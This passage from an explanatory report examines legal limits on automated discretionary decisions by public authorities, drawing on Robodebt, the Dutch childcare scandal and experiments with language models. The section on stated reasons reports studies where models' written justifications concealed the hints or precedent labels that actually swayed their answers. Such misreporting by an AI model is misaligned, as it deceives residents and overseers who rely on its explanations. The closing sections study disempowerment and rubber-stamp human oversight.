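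From 2013 a self-learning risk model scored applications, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful processing of nationality data.

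The case came to light slowly. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, represented parents whose benefits the authority had stopped in 2014 because they used the same childminding agency. The National Ombudsman criticised their treatment in 2017. From 2018, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws uncovered more. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

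A ban on automated discretion would probably have changed little, because officials signed the decisions. There is no sign that the tax authority kept officials in the process to evade such a ban, although an official who sees a high score without an explanation may start by assuming that something is wrong.

The recovery of the money also looked like a bound decision. The tax authority read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole year's benefit even if they had failed to prove only a small part of their costs, and for years the country's highest administrative court agreed. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the authority could, and had to, consider whether full repayment was proportionate. Under a rule like section 35a, if a law permitted automation, software could have issued the demands in September but not in November, although the statute had not changed.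 Such a rule does not protect people while authorities and courts wrongly believe that the law grants no discretion.

The parents' appeals failed for the same reason. An accurate explanation would have told them that they owed everything because one payment was missing, and the judge would have upheld the decision.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Officials had previously compared tax records with the income people had declared, and investigated discrepancies by asking for payslips. From 2016 software did most of this work, and the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

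Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual totals, so the software divided each total evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. This produced errors when income varied. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would show A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits. She would receive a debt notice unless she could find payslips that might be years old.

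In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement. Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with wide powers, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

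The government's own lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not bring an appeal, which would have produced a published precedent. It accepted the rulings for the people concerned and kept using the method for everyone else. It conceded only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a former student.

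Australia had no bar on automated discretionary decisions. Its social security law allows a computer to make almost any decision that the head of the department could make. Even Germany's section 35a would not have applied to the central error, because whether someone has received too much money is a question of fact and arithmetic. The authority had discretion only later, for instance in deciding whether to waive a debt because of special circumstances.

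Article 22 of the GDPR would have suited the case better, since it applies whether or not a decision is discretionary. But a right to human intervention on request could have failed as the tribunal did, by correcting the cases of people who complained and leaving the method unchanged.

### How often people object

There are few separate figures on objections to fully automated decisions. The closest evidence comes from mass procedures in which officials use software to help reach decisions.

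By 2019, claimants in Britain had appealed against about 10% of decisions on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. Tribunals had overturned about 5% of all decisions, according to the Department for Work and Pensions. The benefit can be worth more than £100 a week, so people have a strong reason to appeal. Far fewer appeal when less money is at stake. Drivers in England and Wales take fewer than 1% of councils' parking and traffic penalties to an independent tribunal, though they must first complain to the council, and some cases end there.

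German tax assessments are closer to full automation. Taxpayers have typically filed around three million objections a year, and about two-thirds of those resolved lead to a change in their favour. Many people use an objection to send in a receipt they had forgotten, so a change does not always mean the tax office made a mistake.

The city needs to know what share of wrongly refused residents object, but these figures show challenges as a share of all decisions, including correct and favourable ones. The share among wrongly refused residents could be higher, because people with a good case have more reason to complain. It could also be lower among the residents whom a hardship waiver is meant to help, some of whom are ill, in debt or afraid of official letters. The Dutch scandal suggests that many people with a good claim do not come forward until somebody invites them to and offers compensation,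 which in that case was €30,000.

### The errors that remain

If the city's software decides all 40,000 requests, 4% of the decisions are wrong and every error is a wrongful refusal, then 1,600 residents are wrongly refused. If one in ten of them objects and officials correct all 160 of those errors, 1,440 remain. All of these rates are assumptions, and the table shows how the results change when the rates do.

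| Assumptions | Wrongful refusals | Corrected | Still standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% wrong, 10% object | 1,600 | 160 | 1,440 |
| 4% wrong, 1% object | 1,600 | 16 | 1,584 |
| 4% wrong, 10% object, officials correct 70% of those cases | 1,600 | 112 | 1,488 |
| 4% wrong, 50% object | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| 1% wrong, 10% object | 400 | 40 | 360 |

Reducing the error rate from 4% to 1% does more good than persuading half of the wrongly refused residents to object. To reduce uncorrected errors to 360 through objections alone, the city would need 77.5% of those residents to object. Clear letters and an easy form might double or triple the objection rate, but they seem very unlikely to raise it that far.

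The city could also underestimate its error rate. If it counted 160 successful objections among 40,000 decisions, it might report a rate of 0.4%, a tenth of the true one. A worse letter that discouraged people from objecting would lower the reported rate further and make the software seem more accurate.

The city can correct more errors if it looks for the cause of each one that residents report. Suppose 600 of the 1,600 errors arise because the software misreads rent that tenants pay weekly. About 60 of those residents would object, but a single objection would be enough to reveal the fault. If the city then searched its records and corrected all 600 cases, only 900 errors would remain, with the same number of people objecting. Australia's welfare department had an opportunity in 2017 to trace objections to a shared fault and correct all the affected cases.

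An official could estimate how many errors go unreported by re-deciding a random sample of 400 requests without seeing the software's result. If 16 of the software's decisions were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 2% and 6%, or roughly 800 to 2,400 decisions a year. At 24 minutes per file, the check would take 160 of the officials' 4,800 hours.

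## Judging whether the limits hold as AI systems become more capable

If better software cut the invented city's error rate from 4% to 0.1%, wrong refusals would fall from 1,600 a year to 40, which is probably fewer than the number three hurried officials would issue. Germany's exclusion of discretionary decisions from full automation would then be hard to defend if errors were the only reason for it.

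Legislators, judges and scholars have given other reasons for the limits. They argue that machines cannot weigh unusual cases, and that nobody can explain a machine's results or trace them to the authority's will. They also argue that somebody must be accountable for a decision, and that the state owes people a hearing before a human being. Some of these objections concern how well the machine decides, while others would apply even to a flawless machine.

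### Weighing the unusual case

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case differed in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much like students who had taken the same test, and changing the prompt did not make it act more like a judge. Only about eight judges saw each version, so their results are less certain than GPT-4o's.

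Posner described a further experiment in which human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports his account, from a lecture in April 2026. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner was not entirely reassured, because he thought that law students apply rules just as rigidly and that few people would want them as judges.

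Whether this rigidity is a fault depends on what the law treats as relevant. A war crimes defendant's appealing personality arguably should not affect a point of law, so GPT-4o may have been right to ignore it. But undue hardship consists largely of circumstances that arouse sympathy, such as illness or a fire, and software that ignored them would misapply the city's bylaw.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) tested this conflict more directly in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, comparing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the legal rule against justice in the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Asking the models for reasons made little difference. They became somewhat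 less rigid when asked to predict what a judge would decide, but remained far more rigid than people.

Newer models have since replaced all three. The result may also reflect the instructions as much as the models' ability, since a model that follows the law as instructed has arguably worked correctly. It is still a warning for a city that expects a prompt saying "apply the bylaw" to produce fair decisions.

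A good test result can hide legal errors. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), eight models applied fixed immigration rules to cases that came with emotional stories. Over 9,449 trials, the stories shifted outcomes by only 0.8 percentage points, and they had no effect on how the models applied the rule that an asylum seeker must apply within 365 days. But the American statute excuses a late application if extraordinary circumstances explain the delay, and an emotional story may be evidence of such circumstances. Software given only the 365-day rule could apply it perfectly and still reject people whom the statute protects.

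To handle an unusual request well, an official has to notice what is unusual, find out more, and decide how much it should count. Models have become much better at noticing, and they can also write back to a resident and ask why her savings account is frozen. Greater capability helps less with deciding how much something should count. The bylaw lets the city choose how to weigh a burned-down flat against its need for revenue, and there may be no correct answer for a better model to find.

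Two studies found that AI models judge cases differently from public agencies. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), models compared homelessness cases in pairs, and the results were combined into rankings. The rankings had almost no correlation with the official scores, and sometimes a negative one, and they poorly predicted who received help. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) found that models do not reproduce how child welfare caseworkers reach decisions. Neither result proves that the models' decisions were worse, because the official scores and the caseworkers' choices may themselves be mistaken. Off-the-shelf models also lack information about an agency's unwritten priorities. The agency could write them down, but it would then be exercising its discretion in advance.

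### Treating like cases alike

Human officials are a low standard for consistency. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel and Das, 2026) found that staff in a homelessness service overrode recommendations most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staff may have sensible reasons to spend a budget early, but a family's chance of an exception should not depend on the day of the week. The models that Katz and Zamir tested varied far less than people did.

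However, a model can be accurate without being consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Given several chances, the same five reached 100%, so they could answer the questions but did not do so reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do and what it did every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

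These figures probably overstate the problem for typed requests. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But many of the city's residents would send photographs of their bank statements.

Accuracy and consistency are legally different, as the case of two residents in identical circumstances shows. Suppose the city's software is right 97% of the time. If every request carries the same 3% risk of a random error, the probability that the two residents get different results is 2 × 0.97 × 0.03, or about 5.8%. If the software is instead always wrong about one type of request that makes up 3% of the total, and always right about the rest, the two residents always get the same result, though it may be wrong for both. A test that runs each request once would measure 97% accuracy in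 either case. But random errors lead the city to treat like cases differently in a way that hardly anyone could detect, whereas one objection might expose the systematic fault.

Close calls are more troubling. If a model grants a particular request half the time, two residents with identical cases have an even chance of being treated differently. The city could remove the randomness so that the same text always produces the same result, but residents would still word their requests differently, and the wording could affect the decision. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the format of a question could change a model's interpretation of a legal text.

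An authority might try to improve consistency by showing the model similar past cases. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, using 65 requests under paraphrased versions of nine real policies. Most of the policies were commercial, such as refund rules, but one was the US tax authority's policy on penalty relief, which resembles the city's waiver. They chose requests that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had sometimes approved and sometimes denied, and showed it three nearly identical past cases with each. Changing only the recorded decisions in those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the increase was 32.7 points. One request for a computer game refund went from no approvals in six tries to six.

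Some of this influence is legally desirable, since an authority should follow its own practice. But some recorded decisions in the experiment contradicted the written rules, and the effect is an average over correct and incorrect decisions. An early mistake in the city's archive could therefore spread to later cases.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the researchers removed the recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 points less often alongside strong past cases than alongside weak ones, perhaps because the new request looked worse by comparison. The drop was similar for requests that human reviewers would have approved (24.6 points) and those they would have denied (23.3 points), so it did not simply correct excessive generosity. A resident's chances of approval could therefore depend on which past cases the search returned.

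Katz and Zamir found that precedents made little difference, which seems to contradict this. The results probably differ because Katz and Zamir's cases pitted a clear rule against justice, while Yao and colleagues used close calls and near-copies. Discretionary decisions include many close calls, so the experiment by Yao and colleagues is probably the better guide for the city.

Inconsistency is still a technical weakness, and better systems should reduce it. The city can measure it, for instance by rewording the letters in 500 closed requests without altering the facts and counting how many results change. That test would be hard to run on officials, who might remember the first version.

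### Tracing the result to the authority's will

Austrian law requires the authority to have a determining influence on the automated process. *Regulating by Robot*, a 2017 paper by the law professors Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, pointed out that people have to specify in mathematical terms what a machine-learning system should optimise, which suggests that such influence is achievable. The paper concluded that agencies could use these systems responsibly within existing American law on delegation, due process, discrimination and transparency.

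Coglianese and Lehr wrote about systems with a defined objective, such as predicting which restaurants will fail an inspection. A language model doesn't need a defined objective and will produce a sensible-looking decision even from a vague instruction, using its training to fill in whatever the instruction leaves out.

That training can give a model preferences that no city council has adopted. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models with human participants on 25 legal judgements about what is reasonable. The models' answers generally tracked people's, but were more uniform and tended to favour the government and corporations. The models also occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. A slight preference for the government might go unnoticed in one fee waiver, but it would affect all 40,000 requests in the same direction.

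More capable models can follow detailed instructions more faithfully, which should strengthen the authority's influence, but they also reduce the need for such instructions. A council using a weak model has to decide how to treat savings, debts and fires, because the model needs a page of rules on them before it produces anything usable. With a strong model, the council can leave those questions undecided and may never notice.

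The city could check by giving the same instructions and files to models from two suppliers. If the models disagreed on 15% of requests, the outcome of 6,000 cases a year would depend on the choice of supplier. Agreement would prove less, because both models might have learned the same preference.

### Stated reasons and actual ones

Experiments give reason to doubt that a language model's written reasons reflect how it reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023) gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning justified the choice on other grounds and almost never mentioned the pattern.

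Models that reason at length before answering do not necessarily disclose what influenced their answers. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a higher score on legal tasks would not show that they do.

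Legal experiments show similar signs. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had models decide appeals and noticed that a model occasionally named a winner its own reasoning had argued against. In the computer game case from Yao and colleagues, DeepSeek justified its approval by saying that the complaint was a valid ground under the policy, as in similar past cases. This explanation mentions the past cases but leaves out that the same complaint failed under the same policy when their labels were reversed.

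Officials also give reasons that are not their real ones. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) argues that human minds are black boxes too, and that it is far from clear that machines are harder to understand. Posner similarly said in his lecture that the official reasoning in judicial opinions can differ from how judges actually decide, and that models train on this official reasoning.

An authority can rerun a software decision to check whether the stated reason was decisive, whereas it can't make an official forget a fact and decide again. Suppose a letter refusing a resident a waiver says that their savings of €9,000 are too high. The city could run the request 20 times with the savings removed. If the software grants the waiver every time, the stated reason was probably decisive. If it still refuses, the savings weren't needed for the refusal, though they might have been one of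 two sufficient reasons.

The objection that machines cannot be explained depends more on testing methods and access to the system than on general intelligence, so a model does not become easier to explain just because it writes better letters. The objection may weaken, but an authority would have to show that it has weakened for the system it uses.

### Answering for the decision

In Austria, the authority is responsible for an automated decision just as it is for one made by an official. This arrangement works whether the system is poor or excellent, because people can sue the authority and voters can remove the politicians in charge. However capable a machine becomes, it has no office or reputation to lose. A responsible person will therefore still be needed, but that person does not have to decide each case.

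Responsibility may also become less meaningful when a department head relies on a model that reasons better than the staff. A department head can defend each result of a decision table they understand, but might only be able to say that the model did well in tests. A minister can say roughly the same about thousands of experienced officials, but can also ask any of them what happened.

Posner was talking about close calls when he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." If both outcomes are defensible, a more accurate machine is no help, and the remaining question is whom people can hold to account for the choice. This is a good argument for keeping some discretionary decisions with officials. It is weaker for a €100 fee, since almost nobody would argue publicly about one official's decision to waive it.

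### Hearing the person

A fair hearing requires a decision-maker whom the person might persuade, but who isn't swayed by whoever argues best. Suttle and Lillis measured this balance using 15 appeals on which judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. In about 24,000 trials, four models acted as advocates, swapping sides, and 20 model configurations, some using the same models as the advocates, decided the cases.

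If arguments had no effect, each advocate would have won half the time. On average, the stronger advocate won about 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate won between 63% and over 90% of the time against the weakest.

A model can be hard to persuade without judging well. One small model was among the hardest to persuade, but it had a clear preference in only about half the cases, mostly for whichever side came second. It may have been choosing partly at random. Among the large commercial models, more reasoning usually made the judge slightly harder to persuade, which looks more like independent judgement.

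A fee waiver request has no opposing advocate, so these percentages do not apply directly. But residents increasingly have help with their letters. If a well-written request succeeds where a clumsy one with the same facts fails, the software's decision depends partly on access to a good writer. Officials can make this mistake too. The city could test for it by having both kinds of letter written for the same facts and comparing the decisions.

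To the extent that a hearing exists to produce better decisions, an AI system that takes proper account of what a person says could serve that purpose. Some people believe that the state also owes a person the attention of another human being, especially before it does something serious to them, and no improvement in the system could provide that.

Surveys can show how people react to AI in legal decisions, but not what the state owes them. *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* reports that the more a court uses AI, the less people perceive and respond to its ruling as law. A survey of 2,246 Kenyans, described on Reason's legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, found that judges who relied on computer-generated legal research seemed no less legitimate than those who relied on a human assistant. A judge still gave the verdict in the Kenyan scenarios, which may explain the difference. These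 attitudes could also change as people get used to AI.

### The debate over a right to a human decision

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh argued for machine judges and proposed evaluating them by their output. If an expert panel found a program's opinions at least as persuasive as those of an average competent human judge, he saw no good reason to reject the program because of how it worked. For the city, this test would mean giving experts a mix of decisions by officials and by software, without saying which was which.

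The test's weakness is that persuasive writing can conceal bad reasoning. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Polish judges marked models' answers to the qualifying exam for the country's procurement appeal chamber. The models averaged 72% on factual correctness but less than 40% on legal reasoning. The judges commented that one answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Current models would probably score much higher than those 2025 models. The comment also somewhat supports Volokh, because the expert readers did notice the answer's flaws.

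Solove and Matsumi (2024), by contrast, argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms may never be able to handle, and that automation changes decisions by favouring whatever can be counted. They also warn that people often review algorithmic output badly. These points suggest that adding a human reviewer would not be enough, and that in some matters an official should decide without first seeing a machine's proposal.

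Huq examines four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy, the person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the lack of individual treatment, and wider harm to society. He argues that none of them justifies such a right and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Flint, Michigan, is an example of how preferring human decisions can lead to worse results. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes. It then found far fewer of them.

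Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* argues that individual appeals could increase errors. For example, if mostly wealthy parents contest their children's low grades, and human reviewers wrongly raise them, the results become less accurate overall. The essay favors reviewing how well the tool performs in general.

Huq would not use machines for ethical or otherwise morally charged judgements, or where there is no measurable quantity to predict, although his position is often summarised as a rejection of human decisions. A fee waiver for undue hardship could fall into both categories. If software predicts which pipes are defective, someone can dig them up and check. If it gives a resident a 70% chance of "deserving" a waiver, the city can compare that figure only with its officials' past decisions. Calibrating the software to those decisions could not establish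 that they were fair.

The two camps are therefore closer than they seem. Huq's exception would bar machines from some decisions that Volokh would let them make, and many cases that German law excludes from automation because of the word "may" are routine enough for Coglianese and Lehr's approach. They disagree mostly about intermediate cases, where a decision involves a value judgement but the authority makes thousands of similar ones.

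### Officials as a check on power

One argument for human officials becomes stronger as AI improves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states have served their populations partly because they needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gave those people some power to refuse. If AI takes over this work, governments can function with less cooperation, and citizens lose influence even if no one seizes power.

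Officials can refuse an unlawful instruction, delay it or tell a journalist about it. Some of the Polish counsellors worked around the scoring system for homeless people, whereas software would have applied it as designed. An administration that carries out every instruction immediately, and never objects or leaks, would be dangerous under a lawless government, even though an honest one would find it convenient.

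The argument has limits. Dutch officials signed the decisions in the childcare benefits scandal, and most did not stop it. Officials can also obstruct lawful policies that voters have chosen. Software that can log every instruction might even make some abuses easier to prove, provided the government cannot delete the log.

Rules like section 35a preserve officials' role as a safeguard against the state only as a side effect. A government could comply fully and still need far fewer officials by automating its bound decisions, those that involve no discretion. Preserving the safeguard would require protecting particular posts and powers, for instance in policing or benefit sanctions, whether or not the decisions are discretionary.

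### Repeal, conversion and nominal approval

As AI systems become more capable, a legal limit can fail because the legislature repeals it, someone replaces discretion with rules, or officials approve the system's proposals without really deciding.

Repealing a limit is a public process. Austria's 2026 law needed votes in parliament, and the opposition could object to its safeguards. A legislature can also reverse a repeal, although this becomes difficult once the authority has dismissed the officials who knew how to do the work. Repeal is most dangerous if the legislature acts because software has become more accurate and overlooks the reasons for the limit that are unrelated to accuracy.

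Converting discretion into a fixed rule can be an improvement, because residents can read the rule and argue about it. Capable AI makes this conversion much easier, but doesn't always make it better. A model could use ten years of waivers to draft a table with 3,000 combinations of circumstances. If the council approved the table in a four-hour meeting, it would have 4.8 seconds for each row. The resulting rule-based system would have a proper legal basis, but the council would hardly have exercised the discretion built into the table. A shorter table that councillors can discuss is safer, even if it fits fewer cases.

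Legal limits on automated decisions can weaken without a vote or any change to the statute if officials approve the decisions only in name. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of adjudication in which language models help write judicial opinions while the judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility. This safeguard depends on the judge actually exercising that control, which becomes harder to maintain as the software improves.

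The city's figures show that finding each error takes longer as the error rate falls. Its officials spend 7.2 minutes on each request, so they review 25 in three hours. If 4% of the proposals are wrong, they find an average of one error in that time, assuming they miss nothing. At an error rate of 0.1%, they have to review 1,000 requests to find one, which takes 120 hours. Each official would then come across about 13 errors a year, or one every 17 working days, and would be very unlikely to read every file with the same care.

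A manager would also find it hard to justify the expense. If the city moved two of the three officials to other work, the remaining official would have 2.4 minutes per request, less than half the time needed just to check the documents. The letters would still carry an official's signature, though legally that alone should not help the city. But someone has to prove that no official actually made the decision, and residents have little reason to complain when the results are usually right.

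The override rate is no longer useful as evidence at this point. Officials who caught every error would change 0.1% of proposals, fewer than the Polish counsellors did, while officials who approved everything unread would change none. An auditor could easily confuse the two groups and would need to test them with planted errors to tell them apart.

Nominal approval is therefore the most concerning of the three failures. It becomes more likely as the software improves, and nobody has to announce it. It can also leave people worse off than an open repeal of the limits. Under Austria's new law, a resident learns that software decided her case and can demand an official. If an official instead clicked "approve" after 20 seconds, she may believe that an official has already considered her case.
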